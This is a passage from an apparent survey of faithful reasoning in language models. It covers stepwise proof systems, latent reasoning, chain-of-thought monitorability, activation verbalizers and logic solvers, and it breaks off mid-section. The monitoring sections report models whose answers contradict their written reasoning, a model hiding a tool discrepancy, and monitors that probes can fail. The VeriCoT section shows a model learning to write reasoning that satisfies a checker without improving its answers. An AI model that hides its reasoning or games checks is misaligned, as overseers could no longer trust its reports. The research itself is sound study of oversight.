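A network that is given the statement it has to prove may skip the steps needed to reach it. In the library's case, it might write "Rosa is enrolled, so Rosa pays no late fees" without applying the rules. ProofWriter avoids this by deriving conclusions without the question as input. This works badly on school science, where any handful of facts implies many conclusions that are true but useless for the proof. Yang, Deng and Chen (2022) describe this as a trade-off between valid steps and relevant ones in *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search*. Their system, NLProofS, gives the network the goal and adds a second network, the verifier, to catch invalid steps.

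In NLProofS, the first network proposes several next steps, and the verifier scores each from 0 to 1 on whether its conclusion follows from its premises. The verifier was trained on steps from existing proofs and on invalid steps generated by a program. NLProofS scores each step by averaging the verifier's score with the first network's confidence, then searches for the proof with the highest overall score. A conclusion's score is the lowest among the score of its step and the scores of its premises, so a proof scores only as high as its lowest-scoring step. Facts from the rule base are treated as certain and score 1.

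NLProofS raised the share of completely correct EntailmentBank proofs from 27.7 percent, the best earlier result, to 33.3 percent when irrelevant sentences were present. Without its verifier, the method failed completely on RuleTaker's questions. Two thirds of the EntailmentBank proofs still differed in some way from the students' trees.

Both systems need somebody to supply the facts. Entailer, which Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022), in *Entailer*, presented later that year, gets them from the network itself. It turns each possible answer to a multiple-choice question into a statement and works backwards. For "A magnet will stick to a belt buckle", the network might propose the premises "A belt buckle is sometimes magnetic" and "A magnet will stick to magnetic metals". Then the program asks the same network whether each premise is true and whether the step is valid, and combines the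 replies:

> proof score = (product of the premises' scores) × (score of the step)

Suppose the premises score 0.95 and 0.90 and the step scores 0.90. Entailer multiplies these scores, giving the proof about 0.77. The program also asks the network directly how likely the statement is to be true, and keeps the proof only if that score is below 0.77, since the proof has then added confidence. It treats each premise in the same way, looking for further premises that support it, until more proof no longer adds confidence. Finally, it picks the answer with the highest score. Multiplication gives long proofs lower scores. Five steps at 0.9 each, with premises that are certain, give 0.59, where NLProofS would give 0.9.

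The training data for Entailer's checks included crowdworkers' judgments of proofs that an earlier version had written for wrong answers, such as a proof that a rabbit has six legs because it is an animal and animals have six legs. In the evaluation, people judged that more than 70 percent of Entailer's chains clearly showed how the answer followed. Entailer answered about as accurately as the same network did without proofs.

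Entailer addresses the conflict over built-in knowledge most directly, because it writes that knowledge out as premises. A person who disagrees with "animals have six legs" can point to the sentence, and a follow-up system called TeachMe stores such corrections. But the same network generates and checks the premises, so a false belief held with high confidence passes every check. When asked what could be used to make a telescope, Entailer chose a mailing tube over glass because a telescope is made of a tube and a mailing tube is a kind of tube. This reasoning ignores everything else a telescope needs. Entailer would also be a poor fit for the library on its own, since no network has learned whether Rosa is enrolled.

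Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's chains faithful, meaning that the answer follows from them. A chain can meet this definition whether or not Entailer used it to reach the answer.

### Selection-Inference: keeping the question away from the conclusion

In *Selection-Inference*, Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022) controlled what text each part of their system receives. They first tested DeepMind's Gopher language models on 50 reasoning tasks. The models did fairly well on questions that needed a single step and poorly on those that needed several. Even the largest, with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), averaged only 13.6 percent above chance on the 38 multiple-choice tasks.

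Their system therefore uses the model for one small operation at a time and splits every step in two. A selection module takes the question and the rule base and chooses a few sentences. An inference module takes only those sentences and writes one that follows from them. The program adds the new sentence to the rule base and starts again. Both modules are the same language model, without extra training, and differ only in the five worked examples that come before their input.

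The selection module chooses sentences from the rule base. When Creswell and colleagues let it write freely instead, it often made up facts. To choose a sentence, the program has the model rate how likely each one in the rule base is as a continuation of the text so far, and takes the most likely. It repeats this until it has the number of sentences the experimenters set.

For Rosa, a successful run would go like this:

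```
Question: Does Rosa pay late fees?

STEP 1
  Selection reads:   the question and the whole rule base
  Selection picks:   Anyone enrolled at the college is a student.
                     Rosa is enrolled at the college.
  Inference reads:   the two sentences above, and nothing else
  Inference writes:  Rosa is a student.              (joins the rule base)

STEP 2
  Selection reads:   the question and the enlarged rule base
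  Selection picks:   Members who are students pay no late fees.
                     Rosa is a member.
                     Rosa is a student.
  Inference reads:   the three sentences above, and nothing else
  Inference writes:  Rosa pays no late fees.         (the answer)
```

Creswell and colleagues call this record causal, in the sense that each step follows from the previous one and depends on it. One module receives the question and passes sentences to a second module, which writes the conclusion without receiving the question. The system therefore cannot simply answer "no" whenever the word "student" appears. The second module can write a conclusion about Rosa's fees only if the first passes it a sentence about fees and a sentence about Rosa. In a chain of thought, by contrast, one model has access to the question, the rules and its own draft throughout, and its answer can come from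 any of them.

The selection module may still choose sentences to suit an answer it is already biased towards, and the inference module may add something it learned in training. If the selection module picked only the fee rule and "Rosa is a member", the inference module might well write that she pays nothing. Experiments are therefore needed to establish whether the separation makes the record faithful. The separation does make a bad step visible, because the reader can see exactly which sentences the inference module was given. In this example, they do not include "Rosa is a student".

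### What the experiments found

Creswell and colleagues tested the system on ten sets of questions. Five came from bAbI, a collection of simple stories and puzzles, and five from ProofWriter's data, with proofs of up to five steps. The system used a Gopher model with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with that model on its own and with the 280-billion-parameter version, each answering both directly and with a chain of thought. Answers had to match the correct text exactly.

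| Method | 7 billion parameters | 280 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 2.9% | 31.2% |
| Chain of thought | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Selection-Inference | 58.8% | not tested |

The first row overstates the new method's advantage. The small model scored 57.3 percent without any reasoning steps when it could choose from a list of answers, so its 2.9 percent in that row must partly reflect trouble putting answers in the right form. The comparison with chain of thought is fairer because those prompts contained the same worked examples, with selection and inference combined in one step. It suggests that separating the two raised the small model's score by about 17 points, enough to put it ahead of a model 40 times its size.

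One type of bAbI question does not state the general rule needed to answer it. In one example, the system was told that Greg is a lion and asked what colour he is. It selected the sentences "Brian is a lion" and "Brian is white", inferred that lions are white, and concluded that Greg is white. That is the expected answer, though the premises do not entail it. Readers can see from the record that the generalisation rests on one lion, and can take that into account before trusting it.

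Creswell and colleagues also trained the two modules separately on ProofWriter's proofs, which raised accuracy there to 79 percent. The inference module was more than 99 percent accurate after 300 rounds of training, while the selection module needed 40,000 rounds to reach a little over 80 percent at most proof lengths. Finding the right sentences was therefore much harder than drawing a conclusion from them. This fits the experience with NLProofS, where relevance accounted for half of the difficulty.

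The system could not decline to answer, because it ran for a fixed number of steps and took the last sentence as its answer. For example, if Rosa is enrolled part-time and the rule covers only full-time students, the inference module must still write something.

### Faithful reasoning, with a way to stop

*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (Creswell and Shanahan, 2022) added a way to stop and a way to search, and defined the reasoning trace the system should produce. A trace consists of a starting rule base C and a sequence of steps ⟨s₀, i₀⟩, ⟨s₁, i₁⟩ and so on, where each s is a set of selected statements and each i is the inference drawn from it. A trace is connected if every selected statement either belongs to C or was inferred in an earlier step. A connected trace is valid if each i follows logically from its s.

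In Rosa's trace, s₁ contains two statements from the rule base and i₀, "Rosa is a student", so the trace is connected. The system enforces connectedness by having the selection module output only labels, such as "sent 3", which the program replaces with the sentences themselves. The trace is valid if every inference is correct, but Creswell and Shanahan assume that the network infers correctly and have no proof that it does. In formal logic, a soundness theorem proves that the inference rules are correct.

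A third module, the halter, decides when to stop. After each step, it uses the question and the latest inference to determine whether the question can be answered. If so, it chooses the answer that best matches the inference. For multiple-choice questions, it makes this choice without seeing the question, so it has to rely on the inference. If the system reaches the step limit without an answer, it returns "unknown". The halter should continue after "Rosa is a student" and stop after "Rosa pays no late fees". With the part-time rule, it should never stop, and "unknown" would be correct, unless the inference module outputs "Rosa is a student" anyway.

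A fourth module, the value function, rates unfinished traces. The system tries several continuations, keeps the few with the highest ratings and extends those. This search helped most on long problems, raising accuracy from 38.4 to 63.4 percent on ProofWriter questions that need five steps. Overall, the system scored 88.1 percent on ProofWriter's questions, against 65.4 percent for a network that wrote the entire proof and then the answer. Each module used a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained separately for its job.

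On science questions from EntailmentBank, the system had to find the answer itself, and the results are less one-sided. These are the figures when the input also included irrelevant sentences:

| System | Correct answers | Problems with made-up facts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, then answer | 7.8% | 60% |
| Whole proof, with halter and search | 76.2% | 40% |
| Selection-Inference, with halter and search | 72.9% | 0% |

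Most of the gain in accuracy came from the halter and the search, which helped a network that wrote its proof in one go just as much. The separate selection module kept invented premises out of the record. Anyone who cares only about the answer would choose the system in the second row, but someone who has to check the answer against the library's files would do better with the one in the third.

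Creswell and Shanahan also tested whether the systems used the information they were given. They removed all the facts from ProofWriter's rule bases and left only the rules, so that no proof was possible. The network that wrote a proof and then an answer was still right 61.2 percent of the time, about 4 points less than before. Selection-Inference with the halter fell from 78.3 to 29.5 percent, mainly because it output "unknown" in about 70 percent of cases, which was the sensible reply. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, at least on template English. A similar test on science questions, using facts taken from another question, is harder to interpret because the proof-writing network got 30 percent right, and guessing among the four options would give about 25.

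The search takes a lot of computation. If it keeps five traces and tries five continuations of each, one step takes 25 selections, 25 inferences and 25 ratings. Yang and colleagues concede that running a language model for every step makes tasks with very large searches nearly prohibitive, whereas a solver's steps take almost no computation. The system also assumes that someone has supplied the relevant facts, which Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge is unlikely in most real settings.

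### After general reasoning models

Selection-Inference started from the finding that language models could manage single reasoning steps but not chains of them, which was true of Gopher in 2022. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long chains by themselves. The model tries many solutions, and training strengthens those that earn a reward. Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues point out in *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that the reward typically depends on the answer and its format and does not constrain the structure of the reasoning that leads to the answer. The practical motive for systems like Selection-Inference was accuracy, and these general reasoning models removed much of that motive.

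Researchers still want a record of reasoning that people can check. Senatorov and colleagues pursue this aim by changing the training reward, and cite Creswell and Shanahan's separation of selection from inference as earlier work towards it. Their models write a graph in which every step names the earlier items it uses. For arithmetic problems, a program then computes the answer from the graph. For proofs from ProofWriter and EntailmentBank, the model earns reward for citing the right facts and for connecting them as the reference proof does. They also mention RL-Struct (2025), which rewards well-formed output but does not compare the intermediate steps with a reference.

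Senatorov and colleagues trained four small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On ProofWriter's data, an average of 61 percent of proofs were completely right, compared with 48 percent when the models only imitated example graphs. On EntailmentBank, with irrelevant sentences present, the figures were 13 and 9 percent. Models trained in the usual way, with reward for the answer and format alone, got 10 percent of proofs completely right on ProofWriter and none on EntailmentBank, but their training did not encourage them to reproduce a reference proof. On competition mathematics, free-form reasoning got 61 percent of answers right and graphs only 19 percent. The researchers attribute part of that gap to the models' earlier exposure to the problems, and acknowledge that graphs suit only tasks that break down into explicit steps.

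Generating the graphs takes much less computation than Selection-Inference because the model writes each one in a single pass. But the single pass also removes the feature that distinguished Selection-Inference. One model reads the question and the whole rule base and then writes every step, as the all-at-once version of ProofWriter did in 2020, so nothing in the design prevents it from choosing an answer first and building the graph to fit.

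## The case for end-to-end neural prediction

If a network can reach an answer before it writes its reasons, supporters of end-to-end prediction can argue that making it work through sentences first uses extra computation and may reduce accuracy. Another response is to design systems that can't reach the answer until they have written the reasons.

### What gets lost in sentences

Suppose the library receives an email in Rosa's name asking to change her address, and a clerk has to judge whether she wrote it. The greeting, the spelling and the hour are each weak evidence. But if 20 independent cues are each 1.2 times as likely in a genuine email as in a fake, they multiply the odds that she wrote it by 1.2²⁰, or about 38, which raises a probability of 50 percent to 97 percent.

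A network can combine all 20 cues at once. A reasoner that draws each conclusion from two or three sentences has no natural step at which to conclude "Rosa wrote this". It could carry numbers along, as MYCIN and Entailer did, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on the numbers, and the sentences would explain little of it.

Some knowledge cannot be stated well in a sentence. The clerk may recognise Rosa's signature without being able to write a rule that accepts her hurried signatures and rejects a careful forgery.

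Reasoning in sentences also commits a system to intermediate conclusions early. If Selection-Inference mistakenly infers "Rosa is a student", it adds the sentence to its rule base, and later steps can build on it. The later version with search can abandon that line of reasoning but can't correct the sentence. A network doesn't have to put its internal state into words before it answers, so in principle it can keep several possibilities open until then.

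How much this matters depends on the task. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) trained versions of one small language model to answer either directly or after written reasoning. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the direct version was right 68.3 percent of the time and the reasoning version 62.9 percent. On GSM8k, a set of school arithmetic problems, the direct version scored 25.5 percent and the reasoning version 61.9 percent. Arithmetic has intermediate results worth writing down, while common-sense questions are more like the clerk's problem with the email.

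### The price of a search

A stepwise system needs at least one call to a language model for every step. Suppose a proof takes six steps and there are five possible continuations at each point. Trying everything takes

```
5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,530 steps
```

At three calls per step, as in Creswell and Shanahan's system, that makes 58,590 calls. End-to-end prediction takes one.

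Pruning avoids most of the calls in the full search. If the system keeps only the five best lines of reasoning after each step, it tries 5 continuations at the first step and 25 at each of the other five, or 130 in all. That takes 390 calls, about 150 times fewer than the full search. Keeping only the best line takes 30 continuations and 90 calls. Calls at the same depth can run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of calls.

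This way of reducing computation depends on good ratings. If the system keeps five lines, it discards 20 of every 25 candidates, and it loses a proof if the early steps get low ratings. Even the least demanding of these searches takes far more computation than a direct answer, which matters to anyone who has to answer millions of questions.

### Reasoning models stand between the positions

Today's reasoning models write long free text before they answer, usually in a single call. They can try an idea, notice that it fails and go back, so an early mistake need not be final. They also leave a record that people can read. But nothing obliges the answer to follow from that record, as the probabilities make clear:

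```
P(text, answer | question) = P(text | question) × P(answer | question, text)
```

The last factor includes the question as well as the text, so the network can answer from the question and ignore what it wrote.

In an extreme case from Anthropic's tests, its model Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly gave a wrong answer, such as 48, even though it kept getting the right one, 24, in its written calculations (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

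Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable of this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A supporter of end-to-end prediction would take this as evidence that written steps are partly an aid that more capable models can do without. The same trend makes the written steps a poorer guide to what the model did.

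### Reasoning in vectors

Latent reasoning keeps the intermediate steps and drops the words. Normally a language model computes a vector (a long list of numbers), uses it to choose the next word, and takes that word as its next input. The choice discards most of what the vector contained. A latent reasoning model feeds the vector back in directly, sometimes after a small transformation:

```
Written:   vector → choose a word → next input
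Latent:    vector ────────────────→ next input
```

After a fixed number of these steps, the model switches back to words to write its answer. It needs far fewer steps than written reasoning, which can run to thousands of words.

Developers usually train such models from written reasoning. Coconut replaces the written steps with vectors in stages. CODI trains one network to reason both in writing and in vectors, and to reach the same internal state just before the answer either way. SIM-CoT adds a decoder, a second network that learns to recover each written step from the matching vector.

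Coconut's developers argued that its vectors hold several lines of reasoning at once and gradually narrow them down. If true, this would be the strongest version of the argument about early commitment. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found the same pattern in a control network that went through the same training stages but never fed its vectors back. The pattern is therefore poor evidence that feeding vectors back produces this kind of search.

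Removing the latent steps at test time lowered Coconut's score from 98.0 to 97.8 percent on a task that involves following links through a graph, and from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on arithmetic. A network trained on written reasoning scored 79.0 percent on the graph task and 41.9 percent on arithmetic.

The graph result is striking for end-to-end prediction because a network with no intermediate steps beat written reasoning by almost 19 points. However, its training had begun with written steps, and the networks were small ones based on GPT-2. Aswal and colleagues conclude that people should treat latent steps as "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

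### Can anyone monitor it?

Losing the written record seems to make oversight harder. Ferreira and colleagues tested this by checking whether a monitor could tell when a model had relied on a hint. They gave the model each question twice, once with and once without a remark from the user such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted the model as relying on the hint if the remark changed its answer to the one suggested. The hint was always the correct answer, because a model would rarely reach a particular wrong answer on its own, so giving that answer would reveal that it had used the hint.

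The researchers used four versions of a model with 1 billion parameters. One answered directly, another wrote out its reasoning, and the other two used CODI and SIM-CoT. Since some versions hardly used the hints, they trained all four to use them.

The simplest monitor flagged any answer that matched the hint. Another was a larger language model that read the written reasoning and judged whether it reflected the hint. Other language models were trained to detect reliance on the hint from text. For the latent versions, this text came from SIM-CoT's decoder or from the logit lens, which shows the highest-scoring words for a vector. The last monitor was a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) at the point where it gave its answer.

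The table shows how well the trained monitors did. A score of 1 means that a monitor always ranks a case of reliance above a case without it, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. (These averages come from the scores on later test sets and the reported change, so the last digit is approximate.)

| Version | Arithmetic: text | Arithmetic: probe | Common sense: text | Common sense: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
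| Direct answer | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| CODI, via logit lens | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT, via logit lens | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Latent reasoning was not always harder to monitor than written reasoning. In arithmetic, written reasoning gave text monitors a small advantage because the model's answer disagreed with its last written calculation in 79 percent of cases where it relied on the hint, and in only 4 percent of the others. On common-sense questions, the model could write a plausible justification for almost any option, so the text was less useful for monitoring. Replacing the reasoning with reasoning from unrelated questions, to force a mismatch, raised the text monitor's score from 0.68 to 0.82.

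SIM-CoT's decoder, built to make the vectors readable, did not improve the scores. On common-sense questions it produced little except variations on "People ...".

The probe was less reliable for latent reasoning on new material. When Ferreira and colleagues applied the monitors to another set of common-sense questions, the probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53 for SIM-CoT, but only from 0.81 to 0.76 for written reasoning. The study covers only one small model, whose reliance on hints came from extra training, so larger models may behave differently.

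Probes are also limited as a source of explanations. Each one tests for a single thing that somebody thought to look for, and training it requires labelled examples. A probe could show the library that the network had relied on a clerk's remark about Rosa, but not why she pays no late fees.

### Reading the network itself

Supporters of end-to-end prediction can look for explanations in the network's activity instead of in text it generates. The most ambitious version is to work out the whole mechanism by breaking the network into understandable components and tracing how they produce an answer. That would provide something close to a solver's derivation without restricting how the network reasons.

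Fully reverse-engineering neural networks has proved difficult. In December 2025, Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic towards work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. But Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, proposes a more optimistic working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most individual neurons can already be understood, even in models with trillions of parameters. If that is right, a full account may be more achievable than it looks, though it would still have to explain how the neurons combine.

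Lindsey says that translating activity into text has worked better, and Anthropic now uses such tools in its monitoring. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models:

```
activation → verbalizer → English text → reconstructor → activation
```

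Training rewards the pair when the output activation is close to the input activation. Only text passes between them, so the text has to carry the information. The trained versions recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool, though the model did not say so in its output. A separate method for tracing influences inside the network supported this explanation.

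Editing the text also gives some control over the network. When Claude was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit in the verbalizer's text to a mouse, and "habit" to "house". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the network. This steered the rhyme about half the time, with some odd results such as "a mouse in a house of a cat". An editor at the library would need a far more dependable method.

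Reading activations also takes many tokens. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering the roughly 30 tokens of Rosa's question at just one layer of the network would take about 15,000. Generating that much text to explain a one-word answer uses up much of what end-to-end prediction saved.

### English again

The other side replies that this route ends in English sentences whose faithfulness somebody still has to test. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, and that the text may still describe it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer always wrote "Rosa is on the staff" when the activation represented her as a student, and the reconstructor learned to reverse the swap. The reconstructor would then recover the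 activation perfectly from a false explanation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by rewording the texts and translating them into French, and found that reconstruction got only slightly worse. This counts against codes that depend on particular words, but the swap above would survive any translation that kept its meaning. Their experiments with edited texts are better evidence, because the edits changed the model's behaviour in roughly the expected way. They also report that verbalizers produce false claims about the input at a substantial rate. Claims about general themes are more often right than claims about specific details, and claims that recur across neighbouring words are more often right than those that don't.

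It is also hard to tell whether the verbalizer's text comes from the activation or from the verbalizer's built-in knowledge. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it has the same knowledge. It might write that students pay no late fees just because that is a common policy, whether or not the activation contained that information. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that its experiments do not separate the two sources. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) proposes checking each claim against the model's input text. This can catch an invented fact about Rosa, but a claim about how the network used a fact needs a different test.

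English-statement reasoners have a clear advantage over verbalizers because deleting a statement such as "Rosa is a student" from the rule base removes it from the input to later steps. Deleting it from a verbalizer's text doesn't affect the network unless someone converts the edit back into an activation, as in the experiment with the rhyme. But within a single step, an English-statement reasoner is as opaque as any other network, so finding out whether it used the enrolment rule still requires experimenting on it or examining its internals.

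## The case for translating English into logic

In a hybrid system, people keep their rules in English, a language model translates between English and logic, and a solver draws the conclusions. If this works, the library gets the solver's guarantee without anyone having to write logical formulas, and the language model does much of the labour that made formal rule bases expensive.

When the library limited its rule to full-time students, a network might still have applied it to Rosa, who is part-time. A solver wouldn't, but the language model can cause the same mistake by translating "enrolled full-time" as just Enrolled. So the hybrid position depends on translation accuracy, which is how closely a formula matches the meaning of the English sentence.

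In some systems the solver produces the answer, so its derivation is the reason for the answer. In others it checks reasoning that a language model has already written. Such a check can show that a valid argument for the answer exists, but the model may have reached the answer some other way.

### Translating the whole problem

The position took its current form in 2023 with two systems, Logic-LM and LINC, in which a solver produces the answer. Logic-LM translates a whole problem into the language of one of several solvers. If the solver reports an error, Logic-LM passes the message back to the language model, which tries again. LINC translates the problem into first-order logic several times, runs a theorem prover on each version and takes a majority vote. The papers on the two systems reported substantial improvements over language models working alone, according to *Intermediate Languages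 Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025).

In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) reran both systems on five newer language models, most of them low-cost versions such as GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers. Experts wrote the FOLIO problems, and the ProverQA problems need six to nine steps. The last column shows Canoğlu and Qara's own method, which filters a model's reasoning step by step.

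| Test | Short chain of thought | Logic-LM | LINC | Step filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 80.9 | 83.1 | 78.0 | 88.4 |
| ProverQA | 65.0 | 73.9 | 64.8 | 78.8 |
| ProofWriter | 87.0 | 81.6 | 96.4 | 96.8 |
| PrOntoQA | 99.5 | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The 2023 systems LINC and Logic-LM each beat a short chain of thought on some tests and lose to it on others. LINC scores 9 points higher on ProofWriter, which uses template English, and 3 points lower on FOLIO, where the wording varies more. Logic-LM does better on the two harder tests and worse on the two easier ones. Both systems translate the whole problem at once, so a single missing premise or undeclared predicate can prevent them from solving it.

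### The choice of formal language

The results also depend on which formal language the model has to write. Beiser and colleagues compared four of them on seven language models, with between 8 and 671 billion parameters. Here is one of the library's rules in three of the four:

```
First-order logic:        ∀x (Enrolled(x) → Student(x))
NLTK notation:            all x.(Enrolled(x) -> Student(x))
Answer set programming:   student(X) :- enrolled(X).
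```

The fourth, Pyke, is a language of if-then rules. Average accuracy on PrOntoQA and ProofWriter was 45.8 percent with Pyke, 53.9 with answer set programming, 60.4 with the NLTK notation and 65.3 with the usual symbols of first-order logic. The last two both express first-order logic, and the same prover solved the problems in both cases, so the five-point gap between them reflects how the formulas are written. Part of the gap may be noise, though, since each average has a standard error of almost three points.

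A translation can fail because the solver can't read it or because it gives the wrong answer:

> accuracy = (share of problems the solver can read) × (share of those it answers correctly)

The NLTK notation and the usual symbols did about equally well on the second factor. The usual symbols did better on the first.

No formal language was best for every model. Llama-8B averaged 6.8 percent with answer set programming and 54.9 percent with the NLTK notation, while DeepSeek-R1, given enough room to reason, did best with answer set programming. Beiser and colleagues left Pyke and answer set programming out of their FOLIO tests because standard logic programming can't express those problems.

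Translation helped small models most. At their best, Ministral-8B scored 86.6 percent with a chain of thought and 100 percent with first-order logic, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 scored 99.8 and 100 percent. On problems like these, a capable model gains little accuracy from a solver, so the main remaining reason to use one is the derivation it produces.

### VeriCoT: checking a chain of thought sentence by sentence

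Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, use the solver as a checker. A language model has already answered a question and written out its reasoning. VeriCoT takes the sentences of that reasoning in order and does the following with each:

1. A language model translates the sentence into a formula. It reuses the vocabulary of earlier formulas and adds new terms where it has to. If it can't produce a usable formula after several attempts, the sentence counts as untranslatable.
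2. The solver Z3 tests whether the formulas accepted so far entail the opposite. If they do, the sentence is a contradiction.
3. Z3 tests whether the accepted formulas entail the sentence. If they do, VeriCoT accepts it.
4. If they entail neither, a language model proposes missing premises, drawn from the question, a source document or common sense. The program translates these, drops any that conflict with what it has accepted, and runs Z3 again. If the sentence still doesn't follow, it is ungrounded.

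A chain passes only if every sentence in it passes. Another language model can optionally check whether the source text supports the added premises taken from it, and whether those added from common sense are acceptable.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a rule that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for a benefit, and ask whether Charlie qualifies in 2023.

```
1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob.
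     added premise (question):      the same statement
2. Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023.
     added premise (common sense):  a person's age is at most the current
                                    year minus the year of birth
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies.
     added premise (document):      a child under 21 who lives with a
                                    parent qualifies
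4. Charlie qualifies in 2023.
     added premise:                 none needed
```

In the third sentence, the model misstates the rule, since the age limit is 21. A person comparing the two texts might call this an error, but Z3 accepts the sentence because everyone who is 18 or younger is also under 21, so the document's rule entails the narrower one.

Feng and colleagues say that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second sentence had put Charlie's age at 15 or less, but the premise they give wouldn't produce one. "At most 18" is compatible with "at most 15", so Z3 would find that the accepted formulas entail neither the sentence nor its negation, and the sentence would probably fail as ungrounded. For a contradiction, the language model would also have to supply a lower limit, such as that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023. The chain fails either way, but the diagnosis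 a reader sees depends on which premise the model happened to write.

The added premises are the most useful part of the record for a person, because they list in English the assumptions the chain depends on. They also show how much remains unverified when a chain passes. Feng and colleagues point out that VeriCoT could list "the sky is purple" as a premise that a chain needs. The judging model accepted between 84 and 93 percent of the common-sense premises, depending on the test, and found support in the source for 87 to 96 percent of the others. But it may make the same mistakes as the model that supplied the premises.

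### What a pass is worth

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter, on BioASQ (biomedical questions with research abstracts) and on SARA (questions about tax law). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, did the work of VeriCoT's language model. The fourth column of this table follows from the other figures:

| Test | Chains that passed | Correct answers among these | Correct answers among the rest | Correct answers overall |
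|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

The third column is what Feng and colleagues call precision. It counts correct final answers and doesn't measure whether the reasoning in the chains that passed was valid.

If a tax adviser had 100 answers like those in SARA, VeriCoT would pass about 15 of them, including 2 wrong ones. It would fail the other 85, of which about 67 would be right. A failed check is therefore almost no evidence against an answer. A pass lowers the chance of an error from 20 percent to 13, which is probably not enough for the adviser to stop reviewing. On BioASQ, a pass hardly changes the chance of an error. The check separates good answers from doubtful ones only on ProofWriter, where the English is regular and the text contains everything needed for the proof.

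Most failures were ungrounded sentences. The chain may have contained an unsupported assumption, or the language model may have missed a premise that was there. Chains rely heavily on unstated premises. When Feng and colleagues turned off the search for them, pass rates fell to between 0.6 and 3.3 percent.

They also sent the reported errors back to the model and let it rewrite its reasoning. Pass rates rose to 60.1 percent on ProofWriter, 33.4 on BioASQ and 25.2 on SARA. The share of correct answers barely moved, and on ProofWriter it fell from 75.8 to 74.1 percent. The feedback had mostly taught the model to write reasoning that the checker accepts. This has some value for a reader who wants explicit premises, but a higher pass rate shouldn't count as evidence of better answers.

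### Checking while the model reasons

By the time VeriCoT finds an early mistake, later sentences may already depend on it. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, train models to check their reasoning as they write it. The model writes a step in English and then a formal version of it, as constraints or code. A program runs the formal version and inserts the result into the text, and the model reads it before writing the next step.

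In their example, Alice scored higher than both Bob and Charlie, and Diana scored higher than Charlie. When the question was whether Bob or Diana scored higher, reasoning in English alone led to the answer "Diana". A solver can show that the premises don't settle the question, since they allow both the ranking Alice, Bob, Diana, Charlie and the ranking Alice, Diana, Bob, Charlie.

Cao and colleagues also ran formal checks on ordinary English reasoning. The checks disproved 39.3 percent of the steps in chains that ended in a correct answer and 52.4 percent of the steps in chains that ended in a wrong one. Some of those steps may have been valid but badly translated, so the true rates are uncertain.

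Compared with training on English reasoning alone, training with interleaved checks raised the number of correct answers out of 500 from 219 to 291 in logic, from 163 to 243 in mathematics and from 166 to 213 in general reasoning. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a reward that Cao and colleagues describe as penalising logical fallacies. But the part of the reward for logical correctness only compares the final answer with the known one, and the rest concerns format, length and the number of checks. A model could therefore ignore a failed check and still earn the reward if its final answer was right.

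Feedback from a program can also help by showing the model where to look next. In *SymStep*, Usmanova, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku solve logic puzzles one claim at a time. One part of their program rejected claims that conflicted with earlier ones, and another pointed to the open question with the fewest remaining options. In a small experiment, Haiku solved every puzzle with the pointing alone and 72 percent with the checking alone. The check is also weaker than VeriCoT's because it tests only for consistency, so an invented claim gets through if nothing so far contradicts it.

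### Keeping only the steps a prover confirms

Canoğlu and Qara's method, from November 2026, accepts that some sentences won't translate well and tries to use the rest. It has three stages:

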